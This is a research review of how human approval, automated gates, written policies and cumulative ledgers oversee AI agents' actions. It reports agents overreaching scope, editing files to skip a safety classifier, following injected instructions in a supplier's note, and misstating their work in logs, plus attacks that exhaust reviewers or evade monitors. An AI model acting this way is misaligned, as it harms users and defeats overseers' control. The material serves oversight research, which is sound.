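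Reviewers' habits also shift over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public software projects in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on individual lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so general leniency doesn't explain the rise. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals, but the study did not measure its quality directly. The drop in comments is some evidence that reviewers were also looking less closely.

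Anthropic also compared actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A grade of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm graded 7 or higher, from actions the user had not explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

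This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what triggers a flag. Suppose, as an invented example, that auto mode produced 1,000 flagged sessions, of which 24 were seriously harmful and 600 were flagged only because the agent attempted something that the gate then blocked. Without those 600, the harmful share would rise from 2.4% to 6% (24 in 400), almost the same as under manual approval. The grader was also a language model, which may miss the same harms as the classifier in the gate.

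### How far to trust the trial

Anthropic was judging its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. It reports that business customers using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The published results give no false-stop rate for the testers or the gate on the trial's ordinary prompts, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

The testers had nothing to lose, since the code was not theirs and nobody's work depended on it. Someone guarding their own database would surely do better than 13.6%, but would need a rate more than six times higher to match the gate. The finding that a gate beats a person clicking through prompts can therefore hold even after a large correction. The exact gap can't be carried over to other settings, least of all physical ones, because none of the commands moved or heated anything. A technician standing next to a robot may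 take more care than a tester at a keyboard, or may understand the robot's commands less well, and we can't tell which from this trial.

Outside firms have also tested the gate at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after changes. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack the agent. With auto mode on, all 720 attempts against each of three Claude models failed. But even without the gate, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so that result mostly reflects the models' own resistance.

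In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not keep anyone safe. Willison points out that the gate still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results.

### Danger that the command doesn't show

Independent researchers had already tested auto mode on a harder kind of danger. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine system maintenance: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computer, restarting services and clearing stored files. Each request left something vague. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers, where some of the matching jobs belonged to colleagues.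 An answer key listed exactly what the agent was allowed to touch for each request.

The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected things that were off limits, and auto mode let 115 of them (81.0%) through, partly because edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the file in which the system recorded its jobs or stored objects. In total, 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) skipped the classifier this way. The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions that reached it, missing 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocking 31.9% of the permitted ones.

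Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the exercise on newer software. Claude Code's gate blocked 11 of 24 forbidden actions (46%) and 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gates in two rival products, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, blocked 7% and 20% of forbidden actions.

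| Test of auto mode | Dangerous or forbidden actions | Missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overstepping | 52 | 17% | 0.4% (of 10,000 other actions) |
| Anthropic, trial with testers | 1,053 | 11% | Not published |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | 81% | 20% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier received | 91 | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues, newer version | 24 | 54% | 37% |

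Ji and colleagues warn against treating their figure and Anthropic's 17% as contradictory. Their benchmark is a stress test, run on simulated systems, that deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. A language model also judged the agents' actions, though a person who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 44.

The rows differ mostly in where the danger lies. The testers' commands were clearly dangerous as written, whereas in AmPermBench, whether a command to cancel a job is acceptable depends on who owns the job and what the user meant. The safety of physical commands often depends on context too. A classifier cannot determine from `M104 S75` whether the wells hold water or acetone, so a gate like this one may catch far fewer than 89% of dangerous commands in a laboratory. The file-editing route also has a physical counterpart. If an instrument reads its temperature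 limit from a settings file, an agent that may edit the file can raise the limit without sending the instrument a command. A gate at the actuation boundary would still detect the resulting temperature.

Adding a sentence about scope to the user's request helped most in the retest. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions across all three products broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. They then added one statement of scope to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to a named user and project. On a rerun of the same actions, the miss rate of Claude Code's gate fell from 67% to 8% and its false-stop rate from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated whole tasks with the statement included, none of the three proposed a forbidden action.

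A stronger model in the gate did not reliably have the same effect. In Claude Code, it cut misses from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because it refused to answer and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false stops rose from 23 to 134.

The statements of scope came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which real users' instructions often won't be. Even so, they point to information that a person can add and a gate can't, namely what the user wants. Neither study measured whether users would have caught these errors by reviewing each command, but supplying the missing information once, before the agent starts, takes far less attention.

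### A reviewer who tires

According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal sessions on every plan now start in auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that live services depend on. Its trial found that people stop one dangerous command in seven, but the recommendation makes sense if reviews are rare and the reviewer understands the system, because someone who checks 500 requests poorly can still be useful when checking five.

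Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this trade-off, starting from a comparison between a gate that refers 5 actions a day to a person and one that refers 500. The reasoning comes down to a product:

harm caught = share of dangerous actions referred × reviewer's catch rate at that load.

Suppose, for illustration, that the 5 referrals contain 80% of the dangerous actions and a fresh reviewer catches 60% of those. The reviewer then stops 48% of all dangerous actions. The 500 referrals contain all of the dangerous actions, but a tired reviewer might catch only 5% of them.

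The 60% is generous, since testers caught only 17% early in a session and 5% once tired. Even at those rates, reviewing a short list catches more than reviewing every command, as long as the list contains more than about 29% of the dangerous commands. So a gate does not have to be very good at choosing what to refer, but it needs another way to handle the rest, because any command it neither refers nor blocks runs without review.

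Turan ran a simulation with 125 possible actions by a coding agent, weighted towards hard cases. A language model, helped by some fixed rules, gave each a risk score, and the gate referred those above a threshold. The simulated reviewer's catch rate after ℓ referrals was

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of requests that the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 requests, then loses two percentage points with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. The safest policy for this reviewer was to refer 64% of actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Referring everything let 57% through. With C = 50, the best share rose to 72%.

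Turan says that this is a simulation, not a study of people, and that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer is also unrealistically good, catching more at its most exhausted than the trial's fresh testers did, so the percentages mean little. The trial's fall from 17% to 5% does support the general pattern, in which extra referrals eventually do more harm than good.

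The same model applies to an attacker who surrounds one malicious action with harmless ones to wear out the reviewer. If the gate refers 88% of routine actions and C = 25, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. If the gate refers 26%, the attacker needs about 100. An agent could also wear out the reviewer without an attacker, by doing a lot of routine work before it makes a mistake.

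### How often to ask

Reviewer fatigue is a reason to ask about fewer actions, but designers must still decide when in a long task to ask. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out a schedule for checks based on the time lost to errors. The eight people they watched using agents mostly followed the same routine. They looked at the result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the work from there.

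The model puts a time on each part. Suppose *n* steps have passed since the last check and each step goes right with probability *p*. Leaving aside the rest of the task, the expected cost of checking now is

t(confirm) + Σ *p*^(*m*−1) (1 − *p*) × [*m* t(diagnose) + t(correct) + (*n* − *m* + 1) t(redo)],

where the sum runs over every step *m*, from 1 to *n*, at which the first error might have happened. The first term is the price of asking, and the user pays it every time. The bracket is the price of having waited. Starting from the last step and working backwards, the software finds the set of checks with the lowest total time.

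One simulated task has 16 steps. Inspecting a step takes 3 seconds and redoing it takes 10. If the first step goes wrong and the user checks only after the last step, finding the error and redoing the work takes 163 seconds. A check after the fourth step cuts that to 43 seconds.

Forty-eight people tried the schedule while monitoring a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the schedule cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Checks along the way saved about 29% of the time when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. Early checks also suit physical work because less has been heated, mixed or used up by then.

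Two features of the model don't suit machines, however. It assumes that a person who checks a step always judges it correctly, which the Claude Code trial gives little reason to believe. It also counts only time, treating every mistake as something the agent can redo, so it schedules fewer checks as the agent becomes more reliable. In the 16-step task, it schedules a check after almost every step if each step is 70% reliable, but only one, at the end, if each is 99% reliable. At 99% per step, about 15% of runs still contain an error, and if step 6 overheats the samples, a check after step 16 comes too late. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions count money and risk as well as time, and make checks on high-stakes actions mandatory however reliable the agent appears to be.

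How much an agent loses by asking also depends on what it does while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a later paper that models agents sharing one person's limited attention, found that an agent with other useful work to do should usually ask more often, because waiting delays it less. A laboratory robot could prepare a second tray while someone reads its request to heat the first. The robot saves time, but the person still has to read each request, and someone who answers for several such robots may get fifty in a morning.

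## Rules written in advance: a randomised test of user permission policies

Someone who gets fifty requests a morning from laboratory robots will answer many of them the same way. Writing that answer down once, as a standing rule for software to apply, would save time. The decisions might also be better, because the person would make them before the work starts rather than during a busy morning.

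### The argument for and against deciding in advance

Someone writing a rule in advance isn't holding up an experiment and hasn't just answered forty other requests, so they have time to look up a boiling point or ask a colleague. Software then applies the rule to the 500th action just as it did to the first, whereas the testers in the Claude Code trial seemed to get worse as their sessions went on. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and cites earlier research in which people overwhelmed by prompts granted more than they should have.

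On the other hand, the person writing the rule knows less about the case than someone who sees the actual request. Michael and Roesner give the example of a sensible-sounding rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines, which gets in the way of a traveller who books through a small specialist service. Some systems treat a single decision as valid for all later circumstances, and only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission. For the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, the right decision depended on the scope of the action, its risk, the task and the environment, much of which a rule-writer has to guess.

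Deciding early therefore gives the person more time but less information. It is hard to say from first principles which matters more.

### One simulated day, three ways to give permission

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this question in August 2026 on US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each participant supervised the same scripted agent through a simulated day of email, travel and trip planning, in which it proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the task called for. The agent proposed to phone the airport to confirm the flight, buy $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, announce the trip publicly, and read the user's bank transactions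 and private messages.

One group used per-action approval and decided on all 18 actions. A second group had an automated gate, for which a language model had sorted the actions beforehand. Eight ran without a prompt, and the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, went to the participant. Before the day began, the policy group wrote four standing rules, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically. Yan had fixed in advance which rule covered which action, so software errors in applying the rules can't explain the results.

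Of the 121 people who finished, Yan excluded eight under criteria set before the study, based on their completion times and survey answers.

| | Per-action approval | Automated gate | Written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

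After adjustment for the action and the order of actions, the policy group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the per-action group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the gate, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all necessary actions went ahead in every group. The policy group answered fewer prompts than the per-action group, but the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

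Yan assigned only the first participants at random, then recruited more people just for the policy group because it was small. Without these later recruits, the gap was 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2), so they did not create the result. But that sample had only 16 people in the policy group, compared with 34 and 44 in the others. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if everyone had an equal chance of joining each group. People may have dropped out more often when they had to write rules, and if the more careful ones left, the gap would look larger than it is.

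### How the overreach got through

The policy group's rules left most decisions to the participants. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask me first", 16 were "never" and 10 were "do it automatically". Across 245 cases of overreach, the rules blocked 31, allowed 15 and sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 (67%). The per-action group approved the same seven actions 40% of the time.

If the policy group had also approved 40% of its prompts, it would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, the same share as the per-action group. The rules themselves had little effect either way, and the policy group blocked less because of how it answered the prompts.

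Yan warns against concluding from the 67% and the 40% that writing rules makes people more lenient. The per-action group saw all seven actions, while policy participants saw only those that their own rules had referred to them. Someone who had banned access to private data would probably have refused the request but never saw it, so the people who did see it were likely to be more permissive.

This selection can't explain the whole gap. Even if every action blocked by a "never" rule counts as a refusal, and every automatic one as an approval, the policy group let through 60% of the overreach. The experiment can't show why its members approved so much. They took about nine seconds per prompt, compared with eight in the per-action group, so they don't seem to have been rushing. Writing the rules may have made them feel that a limit was already in place. Some did change their minds. Yan had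 asked participants about similar actions before the simulated day began. In 56 cases, a policy participant who had answered "never" later got a prompt for the matching action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

An action that overreaches also isn't necessarily harmful. Everyone in the policy group who got a prompt about phoning the airport approved it, as did 30 of the 34 people in the per-action group, and it's hard to call that a failure of oversight. The two groups still differ when the phone call is left out, with approval rates of 61% and 32% for the other six actions. No participant had real money or messages at stake, which probably made all three groups more relaxed.

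The automated gate identified all seven cases of overreach, but it could only refer them to a person, who approved 46% of them. If it had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach but also three of the 11 necessary actions, including the ride to the airport. The Claude Code trial also suggested that letting a person overrule a gate is a weakness.

### Why people write weak rules

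"Ask me first" is often a reasonable answer. Before writing their rules, participants judged two examples in each category, such as paying a small necessary fee and buying an optional extra. In 66 of the 140 pairs, they gave different answers to the two examples, so no firm rule could have fitted both. Participants chose an "ask" rule for 53 of those 66 pairs. In the simulated day, three of the four categories also mixed necessary actions with overreach, and the "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions as well as 31 cases of overreach.

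But people also avoided firm rules when their views were firm. In 22 pairs they answered "automatically" twice or "never" twice, but they chose the matching rule in only 11 of these. Both actions involving private data were overreach, so "never" would not have blocked anything legitimate. Participants could not have known this when they wrote the rule, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". If all of them had chosen "never", the share of overreach blocked would have risen from 40% to 54%.

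Participants also wrote the rules quickly, with Yan's timings implying about 31 seconds for all four, or eight seconds each. The experiment therefore shows what people do with a short settings page. It is weaker evidence about rules written after careful reflection, which the argument for standing rules assumes. A laboratory manager who spends an afternoon setting limits for a robot may do much better.

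Programmers tend to make the opposite mistake and write rules that are too broad. Someone who writes a rule to stop frequent prompts has an obvious reason to do this. Anthropic found many standing rules written by Claude Code users that allow any Python program to run, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. The company's automated gate now ignores rules that broad.

Software could instead learn what a person wants and fill in the rules. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share with other software. On average, people chose "always share" 34% of the time and "never share" 11%, and otherwise wanted the assistant to ask again. They chose "always share" much more often for entertainment (56%) than for finance (22%), and were more cautious with sensitive data such as passport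 details. Older participants were less willing to give permanent permission, and those who knew AI well were more willing. Each person's choices were often consistent within one subject, though less so for travel, shopping and finance.

A model predicted 85.1% of people's firm decisions correctly from these patterns, and 94.4% in the quarter of cases where it was most confident. These figures are less impressive than they look, because software that always shared would have been right 69% of the time. The model scored only 67% when it had none of the person's past decisions to learn from. A model that predicted people's decisions accurately would also reproduce their mistakes. When the assistant asked for data that participants wrongly believed it needed, they shared it about 78% of the time.

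A more modest approach builds narrow rules from single decisions. The file system in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lets a user turn their answer to a prompt into a rule for that file or folder, and specific rules override general ones. The agent can't edit the rules. Yan suggests a similar approach for messages, where repeated approvals for one recipient could become a rule for that recipient only. The person then decides with a real case in view, so they have some of the information they would lack when writing a rule in advance.

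### Approving a plan in advance

Plan approval is also a decision made in advance, but it covers only one task, so the reviewer knows much more than a rule-writer does. The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans does not show whether reviewers can tell a flawed plan from a sound one.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The agent wrote plans for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Three plans were correct and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither.

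Participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, the published figures average 87% trust for both flawed and correct plans, so their trust apparently didn't depend on whether the plan was right. One of the flawed plans still led to a correct result about three-quarters of the time, but another never did. In that case, the user had asked for two currency exchanges, and the plan put both into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it always left one exchange out, yet more than 80% of these participants trusted the plan.

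Editing raised the success rate for that plan from zero to between 10% and 13%. But participants also damaged correct plans. In an alarm-setting task, the success rate was 89% to 95% when participants could not edit the plan and 75% to 82% when they could.

Checking each step helped more consistently. In a task to book a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Without step-by-step checks, at most 6% of runs gave the right result, compared with 22% to 23% with them. Most participants still missed the error, but someone reviewing the plan couldn't have caught it, because the agent hadn't made it yet. Across all the tasks, 235 of 717 runs with a high-quality plan ended in a wrong result.

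Newer agents plan and execute far better than GPT-3.5, so these rates are out of date. Reviewers' habits seem to have changed less. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners who used current coding agents. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed straight through the review, and five had accepted plans that they didn't fully understand. They often did so because they could reverse the changes or inspect the result later, which is a poor reason to accept a plan that involves heating something. One plan didn't account for a network restriction that another team had documented deep in its own wiki. A laboratory plan could just as easily rely on a fume hood that has an out-of-order note on its door.

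Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. One practitioner had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave some out. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) nevertheless checked the plan instead of reading the code.

Felder and colleagues built a tool that lists a plan's assumptions, gives the evidence for each and lets the reviewer reject them one at a time. In a trial with 16 developers, people using the tool spent longer on the review and raised more points about what the software should do and how to test it. The result is encouraging, because reviewers can spot a wrong assumption more easily when it is written in the plan.

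### A rule for a heating block

Yan did not test rules for physical actions. Many of the dangers of these actions can be expressed as numbers, a helpful difference from everyday errands. For example, a laboratory might give its agent this rule for a heating block, a metal block with holes that hold and warm sample tubes: "Heat to 80 °C or less without asking, and never go higher."

The rule works well against a wrong number. If the agent requests 95 °C instead of the intended 75 °C, the software compares two numbers and rejects the request, just as reliably after a thousand harmless requests. The table shows some cases that the rule handles badly.

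| Case | Result under the short rule | What would handle it |
|---|---|---|
| The tubes hold ethanol, which boils at about 78 °C | Allowed at 80 °C | A list of permitted contents and a reliable record of what is in the tubes |
| The block stays at 80 °C all weekend | Allowed | A time limit and automatic switch-off |
| An enzyme stops working above 40 °C | Allowed at 75 °C | A separate limit for each kind of sample |
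| The temperature sensor has slipped out and reads low | Allowed, while the block overheats | An interlock with its own sensor |
| Someone is reaching for the tubes | Allowed | A cover or guard |
| A protein sample needs five minutes at 95 °C | Blocked | A named exception |

The time limit is easy to add because software can measure time as reliably as temperature. Limits on contents are weaker because they work only if someone has recorded the contents correctly. Rewording a rule can't protect a hand or repair a sensor, so those two cases need hardware.

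A better rule might allow 80 °C for up to 30 minutes if the record shows a heat-tolerant, water-based sample, allow 95 °C for up to ten minutes for protein preparation, and refer everything else to a person. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many requests are referred. A person can review 2 requests in 100 properly, but if 60 are referred, the laboratory has mostly gone back to per-action approval, as Yan's participants did with their "ask" rules.

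Someone also has to know what the limits should be. Years of use may have shown that 80 °C is safe for a routine method. For a new reaction, perhaps nobody knows where the danger starts, and a guessed limit can look more authoritative than it is. In that case, a person should review the plan, and the laboratory should start with a small amount.

Rules about purpose are even harder to enforce. The rule "Do only what the task needs" would have covered all seven cases of overreach in the experiment, but software can't measure need the way it measures degrees. Even rules based on broad categories can fail. Yan built a separate program that used a language model to match software tools to categories such as spending or deleting. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

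Standing rules therefore suit actions with a measurable quantity, a known safe range and few exceptions. Temperature, running time and volume often qualify, as does money, which is why some payment systems use spending mandates. A rule can set strict limits on the heating block's temperature and running time, but a person still has to check that heating the sample makes sense.

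## Steps that are harmless alone and harmful together: the cumulative approval study

A limit on each action doesn't prevent harm caused by several permitted actions together. Suppose a laboratory lets an agent pump up to 50 litres at a time into a 100-litre tank, and a person approves each addition. The tank starts empty, and the agent requests three additions of 40 litres. Each is within the limit, so the reviewer approves all three. The first two bring the tank to 80 litres, and the third overflows it, spilling 20 litres onto the floor.

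This is decomposition by accident. Nobody entered a wrong number, and the third request is identical to the first. A cumulative limit would have stopped it, because the software would have checked

litres in the tank now + litres requested ≤ 100.

The check needs the tank's actual level, because the sum of past additions can also mislead. If the process had drained 30 litres in the meantime, the third addition would have brought the tank to 90 litres, which is safe.

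When a command's safety depends on the machine's state, even a more capable reviewer needs to see that state. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested four small language models on 15 pairs of cases in which the same command to an industrial controller was safe in one machine state and unsafe in another. For example, opening a tank's inlet valve was allowed when the tank was 50% full and forbidden at 96%. A reviewer who sees only the command sees the same text in both cases, so the same answer to both will be wrong in one of them. Without the machine's state, none of the models could reliably tell the two cases apart, even when they had the safety rules. With both the rules and the state, the best model got 13 pairs right and the worst got none. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15 right, though the same rules had defined the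 correct answers.

### Danger that only the history shows

One reading of a tank's level sums up everything that has gone in and out, but other dangers have no such reading. Suppose an agent is allowed to empty tubes into a waste bottle. It empties a tube of acid, and an hour later it asks to empty a tube of bleach into the same bottle. Together they give off chlorine gas, but the second request contains no information about the acid.

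*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a request to pump 120 litres into the tank at once, is visible in the request itself. In the paper's example of a cumulative violation, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name in the request all look fine.

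Checking each action more strictly may not help. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent working with a calendar disclosed more in total than the user had agreed to in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the stated purpose, this still happened in 20 runs. With a guard that kept a running total of disclosures, it never happened, and the guard blocked none of 120 harmless runs. A second agent never went over the limit even without a guard, so the gap in per-action checks doesn't always lead to harm.

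The total also has to cover every agent that draws on the same allowance. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that may buy one item and passes the job to two others, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but together they can buy two. The suggested remedy is to reserve part of the allowance before acting. With 40 litres in the tank, one agent would reserve room for another 40 before starting its pump. A second agent's request for 40 would then fail immediately, even though the gauge still reads 40.

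Someone who deliberately splits up a harmful job can choose steps that each pass their check and spread them across several days, accounts, suppliers or payments. A running total helps only if it covers all of these. If it resets at midnight, for instance, an addition just before midnight and another just after are counted separately.

Some violations can't be detected even from the full history of one run. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that offers a different free slot depending on the confidential reason another slot is busy. Either offer looks normal, and the leak is visible only when someone compares two runs. Eight of nine language models approved every step of such runs, but eight of the nine flagged the problem every time when shown both runs together. This limitation matters mostly for leaks of information. For physical harm, the history of one machine and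 everything connected to it usually contains the evidence, if anyone recorded it.

### How the ledger works

Hossain and colleagues built the Cumulative Consent Ledger, presented in November 2026, to show that history to the person who approves an action. It works in four steps.

First, a recorder outside the agent stores every action with its actual details and observed effects, without relying on the agent's own account, which can be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used a web agent to order food. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

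Second, the ledger tracks the ancestry of each product. When an agent makes a new file from several old ones, the new file inherits all of their ancestors:

ancestry of the new item ⊇ ancestry of input 1 ∪ ancestry of input 2 ∪ …

This is deliberately cautious, because a file counts as a descendant of everything the agent read to make it, even if nothing was copied. The waste bottle would count as a descendant of the acid from the moment the agent emptied the first tube.

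Third, before any action with outside consequences, the software works out the combined effect of that action and the steps before it. In the invoice example, the auditor receives a file built from raw invoice rows, and in the bottle example, bleach mixes with acid.

Fourth, the software compares this effect with the user's original restriction and returns one of three verdicts. If the relevant history is incomplete, the verdict is "unknown". Otherwise, the verdict is "violation" if the effect breaks the restriction and "allowed" if it doesn't.

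The reviewer sees the original restriction word for word, the exact action, a sentence describing the combined effect, and links to the events behind that sentence. The screen does not show the verdict, so the reviewer still has to decide whether the combined effect breaks the restriction.

### Why "unknown" needs its own verdict

Suppose the pump has recorded two additions of 40 litres each, which implies that the tank holds 80 litres, but the gauge reads 40. Software would allow a third addition based on the gauge, because the total would be 80 litres, but refuse it based on the pump's record, because the total would be 120. The gauge may be stuck, the pump may have run dry, or 40 litres may have leaked. The software can't determine which, so someone should look at the tank.

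If missing evidence counted as "allowed", a broken gauge could lead to a spill. Counting it as a violation would prevent the spill but wrongly blame the agent, so the laboratory might spend its time correcting the agent instead of fixing the gauge.

A stuck gauge contributed to the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in December 2005, one of Britain's worst industrial accidents. A pipeline was filling a tank with petrol at 550 cubic metres an hour. *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (Process Engineering, 2006) reports that the level reading stopped changing at about 3.00 am, although the tank should not have been full until 5.20 am. By 5.20, the pipeline had delivered almost 1,300 cubic metres that the gauge did not show. *Buncefield*, the official account by the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group, adds that an independent switch meant to stop the filling automatically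 was not working.

The gauge system could have exposed the contradiction. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, operators could enter the movement they intended for a tank, and the system could raise an alarm if the measured level didn't match. But the settings for this tank were wrong, and operators had not been using the function properly. A level that stays flat while a pump is running clearly warrants an "unknown" verdict.

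A restart creates the same kind of uncertainty. When the software in *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a system for self-driving laboratories, starts up, it compares its stored records with the real situation. If it stopped unexpectedly during an experiment, it puts the robot in an error state rather than assuming the experiment is still running. The software also calls in a person if the same fault occurs twice in a row.

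### Eighty reviewers and four screens

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests were safe and half broke the user's restriction. The scenarios involved email, documents and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

The plain prompt briefly described the action. A second version added the action's exact details, and a third also showed the user's restriction and a full chronological log. The ledger contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect.

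| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from showing people more information. The unsafe approval rate was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the plain prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the ledger's advantage over the log was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The ledger may therefore be no better than a log at preventing unsafe approvals, though it did seem to save people some time.

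The results by type of violation also leave doubt about why the ledger might help. If it helps by connecting past events, it should help most with cumulative violations. Unsafe approvals of these fell from 29 of 80 with the log to 22 of 80 with the ledger, but the rate fell by nearly as much for local violations, from 10 of 40 to 7 of 40, where there were no past events to connect. Where the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface. These groups are small and overlap, so the pattern could be chance. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a long chain, and that a diagram might work better.

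A clear summary can also make people too confident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a redesigned record of an agent's work. The participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In the ledger study, reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log, but every summary in that study was correct. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers would notice a wrong one.

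Half of the requests were dangerous, far more than in normal working conditions. By the formula from the first section, if 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, reviewers with these rates would make 176 to 187 false stops for each true one, whichever interface they used. With the better interfaces, reviewers caught more dangerous requests but also refused more safe ones.

Even so, the large gap between the plain prompt and the log matters because common products are closer to the plain prompt. Wang and colleagues found that most of the 15 systems with run-time approval request approval for one command at a time and usually show little more than the command itself.

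### The monitor without a person

The software behind the ledger can also block actions by itself. Hossain and colleagues tested it on 120 scripted violations and 120 matching safe cases. It detected 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Among the safe cases, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. The 120 violations were variations on only 24 basic attacks, so they are weaker evidence than 120 distinct attacks would be.

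Two small language-model agents then carried out tasks containing attacks, with and without the monitor as an automated gate. The gate blocked both violations and unknowns. It cut the share of attacks that caused harm from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent and from 48.3% to 5.8% for the other. With the gate, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 safe tasks.

Removing the monitor's record of accumulated effects reduced detection the most, from 86% of cumulative violations to 20%. Without the links between files and their ancestors, the monitor detected 60%. Without the user's restriction, it detected 37.5% and raised three times as many false alarms. General warnings about sensitive actions are therefore a poor substitute for knowing what the user wanted. An attack designed to evade the monitor lowered detection to 75%.

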